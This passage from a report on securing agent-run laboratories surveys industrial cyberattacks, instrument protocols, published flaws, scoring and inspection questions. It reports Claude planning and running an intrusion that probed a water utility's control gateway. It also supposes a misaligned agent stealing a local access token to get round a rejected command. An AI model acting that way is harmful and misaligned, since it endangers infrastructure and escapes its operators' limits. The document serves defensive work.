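A valid command can also disrupt a control network without an attacker. In 2013, messages flooded the control networks of several Austrian electricity companies. *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014* (2014), the annual report of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), says the flood probably began with a command that a gas network operator in southern Germany sent while bringing equipment into service. Some components in the Austrian networks had no defined way to handle the message and sent it round in an endless loop. Operators kept the grid stable only with great effort. The messages also overflowed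 the logs, so investigators could not fully establish the cause. An agent that keeps retrying a command the equipment cannot process could cause a similar flood on a laboratory network.

### Readings that hid the damage

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-studied case of false readings. The plant had thousands of centrifuges that spun uranium gas at high speed in linked groups called cascades. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two quite different attacks on them.

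The earlier attack closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges and strained their rotors. It affected six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them in a loop to the control room operators and the software alarms for as long as the attack lasted. Langner thinks the malware also altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the relief valves stayed shut however high the pressure rose. Similarly, a heater with a falsified calibration could overheat a sample while reporting 60 °C.

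The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It ran them for 15 minutes at up to 84,600 revolutions per minute instead of 63,000. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and then sped them up again, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

Langner found that the speed attack did not replay recordings, although many accounts state that it did this too. It had no need to, because the malware suspended the normal control program, which left the last normal speed in the controller's memory, where any display would have read it. Rotor speed is supposed to be constant, so a frozen number looked normal. A frozen temperature would look just as normal for a heater that is meant to hold 60 °C all night. Langner adds that experienced staff could have heard the centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.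 Sound did not pass through the controller, so the malware could not falsify it.

How much damage Stuxnet did is still uncertain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used international inspection reports to find that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. They judged Stuxnet a reasonable but uncertain explanation, because parts of the attack and the control system's possible responses to it were still unknown. Centrifuges of this type broke at rates of up to 10% a year without sabotage, but the losses in this period exceeded expectations.

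Ordinary equipment failures helped conceal the attack. Langner argues that the attackers deliberately avoided destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once, because engineers would have traced the cause, and probably wanted the rotors to wear out early. A similar attack on a laboratory might lower a yield by a few per cent, and staff might blame a poor batch of reagent.

False measurements can cause harm as well as hide it. On the night of 22 January 2024, intruders attacked a company that supplies heat to apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) describes how the intruders sent commands to the heating controllers in Modbus, a common industrial control protocol from 1979. The controllers then reported inaccurate measurements, the system acted on them, and customers lost their heating. The intruders did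 not try to destroy anything, but they had also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked monitoring, so staff could not see what was happening.

Graham and colleagues work for Dragos, an industrial security company that believes the intruders used malware it had named FrostyGoop. They report that the attacked company served more than 600 apartment buildings and needed almost two days to repair the system, in sub-zero weather. Ukraine's security service told The Record that the attack affected "more than 600 households" and that the company quickly restored service. The accounts differ even though Dragos got its details from a unit of the same security service. The Dragos account is more detailed and gives a timeline, so it is probably the better guide to how the attack worked, but the number of people affected remains unclear.

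### Attacks on the protection itself

In 2017, intruders used malware known as Triton to get into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. In December, FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that some of the controllers had shut the plant down after detecting a mismatch between the programs on their redundant processors. This was the only known physical effect, and it led the owner to investigate. FireEye believed, with moderate confidence, that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

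The controllers also had a physical key switch that determined whether anyone could reprogram them, and software could not override it. Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, said the switch was in the programming position at the time of the attack, so it did not prevent reprogramming. Laboratories have similar weak points, such as a door interlock that a technician bypasses for maintenance and forgets to restore.

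The Ukrainian attack of December 2016 may have had a similar aim. It cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, this time using malware, called Industroyer, that sent the breaker commands automatically. Staff again restored power by hand. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the outage was meant only as the first stage. The malware also contained a component to disable protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. This component failed because of an error in the malware, but if it had worked, operators might have damaged equipment by restoring power to unprotected lines. Slowik inferred the plan from the code, so it is less certain than the outage. The possibility of such a plan is still a good reason for a laboratory to check its cutouts and interlocks before restarting after an unexplained stop.

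At Natanz, the overpressure attack used part of the plant's protection system. Each centrifuge had valves that could isolate it if it began to vibrate, and the attack used these valves to trap the gas. The later speed attack did not interfere with the protection system. Langner expects that the system would have isolated broken centrifuges and vented excess pressure, limiting the damage. Albright and colleagues add that the speed attack switched off the warnings and safety controls in the motors' power supplies, but that the security company Symantec had found nothing in the code to stop the plant from emptying gas from the centrifuges.

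A hazard assessment should include safety devices in its list of equipment that an attacker might command. For example, an attacker could close an emergency valve designed to contain leaks while a reaction is giving off gas, which could cause pressure to build. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works for these devices too.

### Losing control at the wrong moment

An intruder who cannot steer a process may still do harm by stopping its controls. The usual example is an attack on a German steel mill, although the public evidence consists of a few sentences in *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014*. This report, by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), does not name the mill or date the attack. The intruders moved from the mill's office network into its production networks. Control components and then whole systems failed more and more often, until staff could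 not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way. This caused massive damage to the plant.

Lee, Assante and Conway (2014), in *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*, rated the BSI's account "probably true", one step below "confirmed", because no other source had reported the attack. They believed the damage was intentional. The BSI's description supports this only in part, since it says the intruders had detailed knowledge of industrial controls but does not give their purpose. Lee and colleagues also noted that nothing indicated harm to people, and they took this as a sign of well-engineered physical safety systems. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the absence of any report of harm.

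The furnace shows that "stop" is not always a safe command, because some processes need active control to reach a safe state. A reaction that produces its own heat, for example, may need cooling and stirring long after the agent has stopped adding reagent. If a compromised agent or a crashed scheduler stops the cooling, the flask may overheat even if no one gave a command to heat it.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Poland, where intruders attacked several energy sites during snowstorms on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, covers the larger targets. At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operators after the intruders wrecked the devices used for remote control. The farms kept generating power because they did not need the connection to run. At a large heat and power plant, the intruders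 tried to erase the company's data, but security software blocked the attempt.

Many of the devices at the farms still had their default passwords. Where an operator's computer had the basic protection of a different password, the intruders failed to guess it and the computer survived. This is one of the few publicly documented attacks in which protected and unprotected machines can be compared.

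The intruders got further at a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. They stopped several controllers and locked staff out of them, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers never lost heat or electricity.

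The staff recovered quickly, but they had started work while the intruders were still in the network, and resetting the controllers erased the controllers' logs. Investigators needed more than three months to establish that the attack had come through a wind farm, over a private mobile network that the grid operator used to reach both sites. Nobody at the plant would have considered the wind farm part of their attack surface. A laboratory may have similar connections through an instrument maker's service modem or the building's ventilation controls.

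CERT Polska blames the attack on a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute it with moderate confidence to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

### A disputed case

Articles on industrial security often cite a 2021 incident at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, as a near miss. That February, the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced that someone had entered the plant's computer remotely and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used to control acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He said an operator saw the cursor moving and immediately restored the setting. Officials said the water would have taken at least a day to reach customers and that other checks would probably have caught the change.

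In 2023, Al Braithwaite, who was Oldsmar's city manager during the incident, called it a "non-event" and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. Oldsmar should therefore not be counted as an attack, but it may still be a useful example of a missing operating limit. If the setting changed as the sheriff described, the software accepted a dose more than a hundred times the normal one, and an employee's mistake would have been as dangerous as an attack.

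### An intrusion carried out with AI models

AI models have already taken part in an attempt to reach operational technology. In January 2026, an unknown intruder broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them programs that AI models had written. Anthropic's Claude planned the work, wrote the tools and ran them, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data.

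The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While surveying the network, Claude found a server that connected the office systems to the plant's monitoring and control systems. It identified the server's purpose, classed it as a valuable target, read the manufacturer's documentation and tried to log in. An ordinary login blocked every attempt. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had breached the operational technology, and there was no physical effect.

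Dragos concludes that the models contributed speed and background knowledge, not new ways of attacking industrial equipment. Claude identified the server within hours, which usually takes a person much longer. Dragos also argues that defenders can no longer rely on prevention alone and need to monitor their industrial networks. The company sells such monitoring, but the timeline supports its argument, because defenders now have less time between the first break-in and the first attempt on the machinery. The assessment covers models from early 2026, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

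The earlier attacks on industrial plants required rare expertise. The people who planned Stuxnet had to know the exact layout of the valves at Natanz, and the intruders in Ukraine may have spent six months or more studying their targets. Attackers need less expertise if they have a model that can work out what an unfamiliar server does from its documentation, and laboratories publish much of their documentation in scientific papers.

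### How far the comparison with laboratories goes

Most laboratories hold far less energy and material than a plant, so an attack on one can't black out a city or flood a valley. But people work much closer to the equipment, and small volumes heat up quickly, which can leave far less time to respond than the four hours the owner of the Norwegian dam had. A 500-watt heater could bring 100 millilitres of water from 60 °C to boiling in about half a minute if all the heat went into the water, and perhaps in a few minutes on a real hotplate.

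Constant change makes a laboratory harder to attack in some ways. Langner notes that the overpressure attack depended on such precise details of the plant that almost any change could have made the attack fail, and that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade. An attack prepared months in advance would probably fail in a laboratory that rearranges its instruments every week.

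A compromised agent wouldn't have this problem, because the laboratory gives it an up-to-date description of every device. Frequent changes also make the defender's job harder. Graham and colleagues recommend looking for control traffic that deviates from normal behaviour, but a laboratory that runs a new procedure every day has little normal behaviour to use for comparison.

Industrial plants and laboratories may differ most in what limits the damage from an attack. The table below lists the protection that mattered most in each of six incidents and whether a laboratory would have it. The last column is a general judgement, and individual laboratories will vary.

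| Incident | What limited the harm | Would a laboratory have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, speed attack | A protection system that could isolate failing centrifuges | Partly. Many heaters have a cutout, but few benches have a system that isolates one failing device from the rest |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Staff who could operate the equipment by hand | Usually during the day, often not at night |
| Triton, 2017 | Safety controllers that checked their own programs | Rarely. Many laboratories have no separate safety controller |
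| Norwegian dam, 2025 | A river with spare capacity | Yes, if the laboratory keeps quantities small |
| Large Polish plant, 2025 | Security software on the company's computers | Often not on instrument computers that run old operating systems |
| Smaller Polish plant, 2025 | Staff on site and backups of the controllers' programs | Only if someone has saved each instrument's settings and is there to reload them |

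In two of the six incidents, protection depended on staff being present. An agent-run laboratory that works through the night without staff lacks this protection and needs physical limits instead. The industrial record is therefore a better guide to how harm happens than to how well a laboratory would withstand it. It is also a poor guide to how often laboratories will be attacked, since investigators or governments have linked most of these cases to states in conflict, which may have less reason to attack a laboratory.

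No publicly known attack appears to have caused physical harm through laboratory automation. The closest case is probably the 2021 intrusion at the University of Oxford, where intruders disabled a pressure alarm but caused no known injuries. Attacks on a laboratory's information systems can also harm patients by delaying test results, without sending false commands to equipment. In 2024, ransomware disrupted Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

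The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. Few laboratories have to report a hotplate fire as a possible cyberattack, and few keep the logs that would reveal an attack. Even with trained operators and a national response team, the smaller Polish plant reported the attack as a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of similar events elsewhere that day, and it now urges organisations to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

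## Inspecting instruments: control protocols and published flaws

The intruders in Lviv could command the heating controllers over Modbus because basic Modbus lets any computer that can reach a controller change its settings without logging in. Many laboratory instruments also accept commands without a login, and their manufacturers don't treat this as a flaw because the instruments are working as designed. An inspector therefore has to check what an instrument's control protocol allows, as well as whether its software has known flaws.

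### How instruments accept commands

Balances, pumps and heaters often take commands over a serial cable, which carries characters between one computer and one device. The cable has no login or encryption, but an intruder would have to touch it or take over the computer at the other end. Laboratories sometimes lose this protection by plugging the cable into a converter that puts the instrument on the network. The instrument then accepts commands from any device that can reach the converter.

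Standard Commands for Programmable Instruments (SCPI), introduced in 1990, is a set of short text commands for power supplies, oscilloscopes and similar equipment. SCPI does not specify how the commands are sent, so they may travel over a USB cable or an ordinary network. It has no login or encryption of its own, but HiSLIP 2.0, a newer network transport, can add both if the instrument and the controlling software support it.

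Many SCPI instruments can report the highest value they accept. Some also have an adjustable protection level, such as the voltage at which a power supply cuts its output. But the connection that sets the voltage can usually raise the protection level too, so this protection is much less useful against a compromised agent than against a mistaken one.

Modbus messages don't carry units. A driver writes a bare number into a numbered register, so the mismatch between the replacement heater and its old driver could easily happen again here. The protocol has an error code for an illegal value, but under its specification the code does not mean the number is unreasonable for the process. A secured version from 2018 adds encryption and certificates (digital identity documents) that can include the sender's role, but older devices generally cannot use it.

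Particle accelerators, telescopes and X-ray facilities often use the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System (EPICS). Each quantity has a name that programs on the network use to read or write it. A site can add rules about who may write to which quantities. In the older of the two EPICS protocols, the sender's computer supplies the username and the server does not verify it, so the rules guard against accidental changes but not against someone who sends a false username. Developers have been adding encryption and certificates to the newer protocol.

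EPICS handles physical limits better than it handles logins. An engineer can set a maximum and minimum for an output, and the software changes any request outside that range to the nearest allowed value. If the maximum is 100 °C, a request for 600 °C becomes 100 °C. This prevents the worst outcome, but the adjusted value can still ruin a sample, and the agent may not receive an error. An inspector should find out whether the software rejects or adjusts values outside each limit, and whether someone can change the limit over the same network.

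Many complex instruments, such as the microscopes for which dos Reis and Dravid specified a bridge program, accept commands only through the manufacturer's application. Security then depends on that application. A program that uses its interface often has the rights of whoever logged in to the computer, so if the staff share one administrator login, the agent gets an administrator's rights.

Two newer standards do much more. A consortium of instrument makers and users designed SiLA 2 for laboratories. Each instrument runs a small server that publishes its commands, with their parameters and units. A command's definition can include limits, so a heater can publish a range of 4 to 95 °C and reject any setting outside it. The standard makes logins and permissions optional. It requires encryption, but some development kits can start a server without it, which is convenient for testing, and developers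 can easily forget to turn encryption on afterwards.

SiLA 2 instruments may also be reachable from further away than their owners expect. Version 1.1 of the standard introduced cloud connections, according to the documentation of UniteLabs, a company that sells laboratory integration software. UniteLabs also offers a gateway that connects older SiLA 2 servers to its platform, so older instruments may be online too.

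OPC UA comes from industrial automation. The OPC Foundation, which maintains it, says it supports encrypted and signed messages, logins by password or certificate, and separate permissions for reading values, writing them and browsing the device's description. Its security specification also covers auditing, which means recording actions for later review. An audit record on the instrument's side is valuable when the agent's own log is in doubt.

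The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) is an OPC UA companion specification that describes laboratory devices, including their functions, programs and current state. It relies on OPC UA for security, although a companion specification can set a stricter minimum. For example, the OPC Foundation's *Application Security*, written for plastics moulding machines, requires certificates and signed messages but not encryption. The OPC Foundation has since deprecated the cryptographic settings it names. A purchaser who asks only for "OPC UA" or "LADS" has therefore not specified a security level.

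The table separates what each specification allows from what laboratories are likely to have switched on.

| Interface | Identifies the sender? | Encrypts? | Limits permissions? | Can state a physical limit? | Usually switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial link | No | No | No | Only through the device's own commands | Physical access control at most |
| SCPI | Only with a secured transport | Only with a secured transport | Not in SCPI itself | Often, but the sender may be able to change it | No login, no encryption |
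| Modbus | Only in the secured version | Only in the secured version | Only in the secured version | No | Basic version with no login |
| EPICS | By an unverified name in the older protocol | Only in secured versions of the newer protocol | Yes, if the site writes rules | Yes | Open access on the control network unless the site adds rules |
| Vendor interface | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Rights of the logged-in user |
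| SiLA 2 | Optional login | Yes | Optional | Yes | Encryption; logins less often |
| OPC UA with LADS | Yes, by password or certificate | Yes | Yes, down to single values | It can describe a range, which the device may or may not enforce | Varies; some servers accept anonymous or unencrypted connections |

The last column is a general judgement, because no public survey appears to cover laboratory instruments. The best related evidence is a 2020 internet scan for OPC UA servers by Dahlmanns and colleagues, which found security problems in the configuration of 92% of them, such as missing access control or disabled security functions. Servers exposed to the internet are probably worse run than most, so the share in laboratories may be lower. The scan still shows that a protocol's good specification is weak evidence that a device using it is secure.

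One criticism of all these standards is that they suit a fixed workflow, which an engineer writes once, tests and then repeats. An agent chooses its actions at run time and may use a sequence that nobody has tested. Anthropic made a related criticism, at least implicitly, when it added plain-language tags to the Model Hardware Standard.

SiLA 2 and OPC UA let a program query an instrument for its commands, units and limits in a standard form, which is much of what an agent needs, but they do not prescribe a workflow. An instrument can also reject a command that doesn't suit its current state, such as starting a run with the lid open.

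This reply is convincing for single instruments but less so for a bench with several. In Thomas's reactor example, the catalyst valve could still open without cooling water, because its description would cover only the valve. In a fixed workflow, the engineer who wrote the steps made sure the valve opened only when cooling water was running. With an agent, somebody has to put that condition into a command check or an interlock.

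### Flaws in remote access

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes advisories on flaws in industrial and medical equipment, but few concern laboratories. Of the eight advisories CISA (2026) issued on 26 May 2026, six covered products of the engineering company ABB, one covered motor drives, and one covered a bioreactor. Laboratory advisories may be rare partly because few people have looked for flaws in laboratory equipment.

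The bioreactor was the Eppendorf BioFlo 320, which grows cells under controlled conditions. According to CISA's *Eppendorf BioFlo 320* (2026), its remote screen-sharing feature used a hard-coded password (one the manufacturer had built into the software) and sent its traffic unencrypted. Someone who had the password and could reach a unit with remote access enabled would have access to everything on its control panel. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-7251 in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

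Eppendorf had always shipped the units with the feature off, and users could turn it on only at the unit itself. This limits the number of exposed bioreactors, but laboratories that wanted to run them remotely are the most likely to have turned it on. Eppendorf's update permanently removes the feature. The company also removed the setup instructions from its current manuals, but this doesn't protect units where someone had already enabled the feature. CISA advises users to check the setting, restrict who can change it and install version 5.0 of the software as soon as possible. It had received no reports of public exploitation.

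Removing the screen-sharing feature is a better fix than changing the password, because a laboratory could otherwise use it to let an agent operate the old control panel. The agent would then have access to every function of the panel, including any its task did not require. A laboratory that loses this connection should replace it with one that offers only the commands the agent needs.

Hard-coded passwords are an old problem in laboratory equipment. In 2022, CISA reported them in the BD Totalys MultiProcessor, a machine that prepares patients' cell samples. The manufacturer advised users to restrict physical access to it and to follow standard security practices if they had to connect it to a network. These measures leave the password working but reduce the number of people who can use it.

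Before version 24.06, MinKNOW, the software that runs Oxford Nanopore's DNA sequencers, enabled remote access by default and relied on network addresses instead of proof of identity. CISA's *Oxford Nanopore Technologies MinKNOW* (2025) warns that an outsider on the same network could watch the sequencing, pause or stop data collection, or send the output elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Florida reported this flaw and two others. CISA knew of no public exploitation.

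The advisory recommends upgrading to a version later than 24.11. It is inconsistent about whether the two other flaws affect 24.11 itself, so installing a later version is more cautious than stopping at 24.11. Users who remain on 24.06 should keep remote access off unless they strictly need it.

An inspector who searched only the CVE catalogue could have missed the remote access flaw for almost a year. CISA published its advisory on 21 October 2025, but the catalogue entry did not appear until 2 September 2026, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-35585* (2026). It is safer to check the manufacturer's and CISA's notices as well.

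In April 2023, CISA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that software on several Illumina DNA sequencers accepted network connections it should have refused. An intruder could have taken control of the instrument's computer and changed settings or results. Illumina issued a patch, and the agencies knew of no exploitation at the time.

In January 2024, CISA described flaws in Emerson's Rosemount gas chromatographs, which measure the components of a gas mixture. The most serious flaw let someone on the network run commands on the instrument without logging in. Emerson fixed the flaws with new firmware, and CISA again knew of no public exploitation. The instrument only takes measurements, but a plant or reactor that uses them to adjust a process could respond dangerously to false ones, as the heating system in Lviv did.

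### Flaws inside the instrument's computer

In the second MinKNOW flaw, the software stored an access token, which works like a temporary password, where any user or program on the sequencer's computer could read it. If remote access was on, a stolen token could give someone lasting control of the sequencer. The third flaw let a local program stop MinKNOW from creating the token, after which the software could no longer command the sequencer.

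Security staff usually consider such flaws less urgent because an attacker first has to get onto the computer, but an AI agent may already be running there. If a laboratory runs an agent on the instrument's computer with command-line access, the agent may be able to read whatever other local programs can read. A misaligned agent looking for a way around a rejected command could find a poorly protected token without outside help. Running the agent on a separate computer, under its own restricted account, removes much of this risk.

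Privilege escalation, another weakness of this kind, lets someone with a limited account gain rights the account should not have. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Privileged Escalation Vulnerability on the Torrent Suite Dx software* (2026) reports such a flaw in the company's clinical DNA sequencing software, with a fix for version 5.14.2. Users of earlier versions must first upgrade to 5.14.2 to install the fix. Such flaws matter to anyone who relies on a restricted account to contain an agent.

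An attack that has nothing to do with the instrument can also disable the instrument's computer. Reed and Dunaway (2019), in *Cyberbiosecurity Implications for the Laboratory of the Future*, describe how the NotPetya malware hit the drug company Merck in 2017. The attack interrupted vaccine production and cost the company almost $1 billion, although it was not aimed at Merck's production controls. Merck had to borrow vaccine worth $240 million from a US government stockpile. A sequencer or microscope that runs on an ordinary Windows computer is vulnerable to the same kind of attack, even if nobody finds a flaw in the instrument itself.

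### Results altered after the measurement

Forensic laboratories identify people with genetic analyzers, which measure DNA fragments and save the measurements in a file for other software to interpret. On 31 July 2026, Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Unknown File Modification Risk for Applied Biosystems Human Identification Software* (2026) disclosed that someone who got past a laboratory's controls could alter these files almost undetectably before the analysis software loaded them. An altered file could lead to the wrong person being imprisoned, although the flaw, CVE-2026-17583, does not let an attacker make a machine move or heat.

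Forensic's *Security Flaw Left Popular DNA Software Vulnerable to Hacking for 30 Years* reports that the weakness may date from 1995 and that most American crime laboratories use the software to read DNA evidence. The researchers who found the flaw used code written by AI models. Nathan Adams, one of the people who reported it, took about 45 minutes to alter a file for the first time.

Thermo Fisher's updates add digital signatures, which allow software to detect whether a file has changed since the instrument signed it. This is the right kind of fix, but it protects only new files. It also works only if the analysis software checks the signature and rejects files that fail, which another company's software may not do. A signature also cannot show that the measurement was correct. If samples were mixed up, the resulting file would still have a valid signature.

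Thermo Fisher no longer supports the software for three older groups of analyzers, so that software will get no update. For these analyzers, the company recommends keeping a documented chain of custody, encrypting the storage, restricting access to the files and limiting network connections. In a laboratory with an agent, restricting access should mean that the agent can read original result files and process copies of them, but never overwrite the originals.

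Thermo Fisher knows of no case in which someone exploited the flaw, as ThaiCERT's *Thermo Fisher Releases Fix for DNA Analysis Software Vulnerability* (2026) also reports. This is weak evidence that no one has, because exploiting the flaw leaves almost no trace. A lack of known cases would be more reassuring for the bioreactor, where staff might notice a changed setting.

CISA's "no known exploitation" is also limited evidence that no attacks have occurred, because it refers to public exploitation that somebody has reported to the agency. In 2019, Reed and Dunaway knew of no requirement for most US biological laboratories to report events such as an intruder switching off equipment or destroying samples. Even laboratories that handled the most strictly regulated pathogens had to tell the responsible government programme only about loss, theft, release or exposure, not about the destruction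 of organisms in a cyberattack. The rules may have changed since.

### The attack surface of the wet laboratory

Advisories cover one product at a time, but *The Attack Surface of Wet Lab Automation* (Dalal, Oren and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main types of robot in biological laboratories, including liquid handlers. According to the review, the features that make these robots attractive also expose them to attack: operators can control them remotely and without programming skills, and the work is spread over several machines and programs. An attacker could change an experiment, affect a medical product or alter test results.

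Dalal and colleagues argue that defences at the edge of the network are not enough and that a laboratory also has to consider its machines, its local and cloud software, and the biological procedures themselves. The procedures are easy to overlook because they look like scientific content, but a liquid handler runs them as programs.

One of the team, Rami Puzis, has also worked on the security of automated PCR, the method of copying DNA that laboratories used for many COVID-19 tests. According to the Ben-Gurion University source *Rami Puzis*, robots execute scripted procedures from online repositories, and people designed these procedures to be efficient and to withstand failures, not attacks. The source also reports a security weakness in the design of the standard PCR procedure.

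A weakness in a procedure may have no CVE number, and no manufacturer is responsible for issuing an update, so the laboratory has to protect its own procedures. It can keep an approved copy of each one where the agent cannot edit it, compare that copy with what the scheduler is about to run, and have a person review the differences. This works well for routine tests but is much harder in research, where there may be no approved version to compare against.

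The attack surface also includes equipment that does not look like a robot. Reed and Dunaway mention networked freezers and incubators, where a changed setting could destroy irreplaceable samples. They also mention systems that disinfect liquid waste. If someone shortened the treatment, live organisms could reach the sewer. An inspector who lists only the devices the agent is supposed to use will miss this equipment.

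### What a severity score measures

Most advisories include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but this score does not measure the danger of physical harm.

The CVSS base score combines how easily an attacker can use a flaw with its effect on the software and data. In version 3.1, ease of attack depends on whether the attacker can work over a network, how complex the attack is, whether it needs an account, and whether another user has to do something. The effect covers confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps working).

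The BioFlo flaw scores 9.8 in this version. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-17583* (2026), an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team, gives the genetic analyzers 8.4. The published entries behind the two scores are identical except that an attacker can use the BioFlo flaw over a network, while the genetic analyzer flaw requires local access. For flaws of this kind, the base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up:

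- BioFlo 320: 3.9 for ease of use + 5.9 for effect = 9.8
- Genetic analyzers: 2.5 for ease of use + 5.9 for effect = 8.4

The effects of taking over a bioreactor and altering a DNA profile therefore receive the same number. The calculation does not include what is growing in the bioreactor, who is standing beside it or whether a court will use the DNA profile.

A flaw's CVSS score also depends on who calculates it. For the genetic analyzers, Thermo Fisher Scientific gives 8.2 under CVSS version 4.0, while Lutra Security's *Thermo Fisher Applied Biosystems Genetic Analyzers Missing Support for Integrity Check* (2026) reproduces an official record that lists 8.3, also under version 4.0. ThaiCERT calls the flaw critical, a label that CVSS reserves for scores of 9.0 and above. CERT.hr rates the flaw's effect on confidentiality as high, but the record that Lutra Security reproduces lists no effect.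 Because scores vary in this way, differences of a few tenths should not decide what a laboratory fixes first.

Version 4.0 has an optional entry for human safety, but the published scores for the bioreactor and the genetic analyzers understandably leave it out, because a manufacturer or government agency cannot know how each customer uses a device. Blue Goat Cyber's *Thermo Fisher Applied Biosystems Genetic Analyzers* makes the same point about the scores for medical devices and recommends recalculating them for the actual installation. The company, which sells security services to device manufacturers, then combines ease of attack with a separate assessment of harm. It rates the risk from a flaw of medium difficulty as low if the harm would be negligible and high if the harm would be critical or catastrophic.

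A laboratory can do this with its hazard table. The advisory shows which commands an intruder could send and how easily, and the table shows what those commands could do. The 9.8 score hardly matters for an updated BioFlo that has no remote access and grows harmless yeast. A hotplate on the network behind a serial converter could start a fire, yet it may have no score at all, because a missing login in an old protocol doesn't count as a newly discovered flaw.

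Agents are another reason to recalculate the published scores. A flaw that requires local access gets a lower score because that access is usually hard for attackers to get, but a laboratory may already have given it to the agent. The published scores for the two MinKNOW token flaws and the genetic analyzers probably understate how easily a compromised agent could do harm.

### Questions for each instrument

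An inspector should ask whoever runs the instrument the following questions, and check the answers at the device where possible. Some manufacturers publish a security guide for each product that answers several of these questions. For example, Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Product security information guide* (2026) covers a single version of its Diomni software and expires after a year. If a manufacturer has no such guide, the purchaser can ask for the answers in writing before buying.

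- **What is the exact model and software version, and does the manufacturer still support it?** Include the version of the computer's operating system. Check the version against the manufacturer's own notice, because summaries can be wrong. Blue Goat Cyber describes the affected software for one genetic analyzer as versions below 4.0.2, but Thermo Fisher's list includes 4.0.2 itself.
- **How many ways can a command reach it?** Count the front panel, cables, network connections, screen-sharing, cloud services and the manufacturer's service access. Record which are switched on today, whatever the manual gives as the default.
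- **Can a computer without credentials read a value from it?** If so, find out whether the same computer could also write one. A request for the current temperature is usually a harmless way to start, but get the operator's agreement first, because some old devices respond badly to unexpected messages.
- **Does the agent have its own account?** A shared login makes it impossible to restrict the agent alone or to tell its commands from a technician's.
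- **What can that account do beyond the task?** It should not be able to change limits, calibrations, user accounts or firmware.
- **Where is each operating limit, and who can change it?** A limit that the agent can raise over its normal connection protects only against mistakes. Find out whether a value outside the limit produces an error or a silent adjustment.
- **Which published flaws apply, and when did someone last check?** Look for notices from the manufacturer and CISA as well as CVE entries. For each flaw that remains unfixed, record what the laboratory does instead.
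- **Can anyone alter a result between the instrument and the analysis?** If the files carry signatures, change a copy of one and see whether the analysis software rejects it.
- **Who can edit the procedures it runs?** This includes the people who maintain any online repository from which the laboratory downloads them.
- **What does it do when the connection drops or the controlling computer restarts?** A heater might hold its last temperature indefinitely, switch off or return to a default, and the right behaviour depends on the experiment.
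- **What stops it if all its software is wrong?** The answer should be a physical device that someone can point to, such as a thermal cutout or a relief valve, with the date of its last test.

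## Inspecting networked robots

A thermal cutout can protect a heater because a heater becomes dangerous in one predictable way, by overheating. The danger from a robot arm is harder to predict because it depends on where people and other machines are, and the robot's controllers get this information only from sensors. Swinging to the left is harmless over an empty bench but could break someone's fingers a second later, so no fixed limit on position separates safe commands from dangerous ones.

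Mobile robots also make a laboratory's network harder to divide. A robot that carries samples between rooms may connect to several wireless access points, the lifts, the doors and a central server, whereas a fixed instrument such as a balance usually stays on one network. If a laboratory keeps its instruments and offices on separate networks, an inspector should check whether a robot connects to both.

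### What controls a robot

The motion controller is the computer that turns commands such as "move to this position" into currents for the motors. For mobile robots, a fleet server decides where each robot goes and sends it its jobs. A separate safety controller monitors the emergency stop button and often a laser scanner. It stops the motors if someone presses the button or comes too close, whatever the motion controller is doing.

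*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, describes attacks on controllers as dangerous because they bypass high-level reasoning and distort the robot's movements directly. A command check at the agent's tool server does not stop these attacks. Intruders can also attack through the language model that plans the robot's task, but flaws in the controllers would remain even if the model never made a mistake.

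An inspector should find out which computer each part runs on and which parts can change the others. If the motion controller can reprogram the safety controller, the two are not independent.

### What ROS does about identity and encryption

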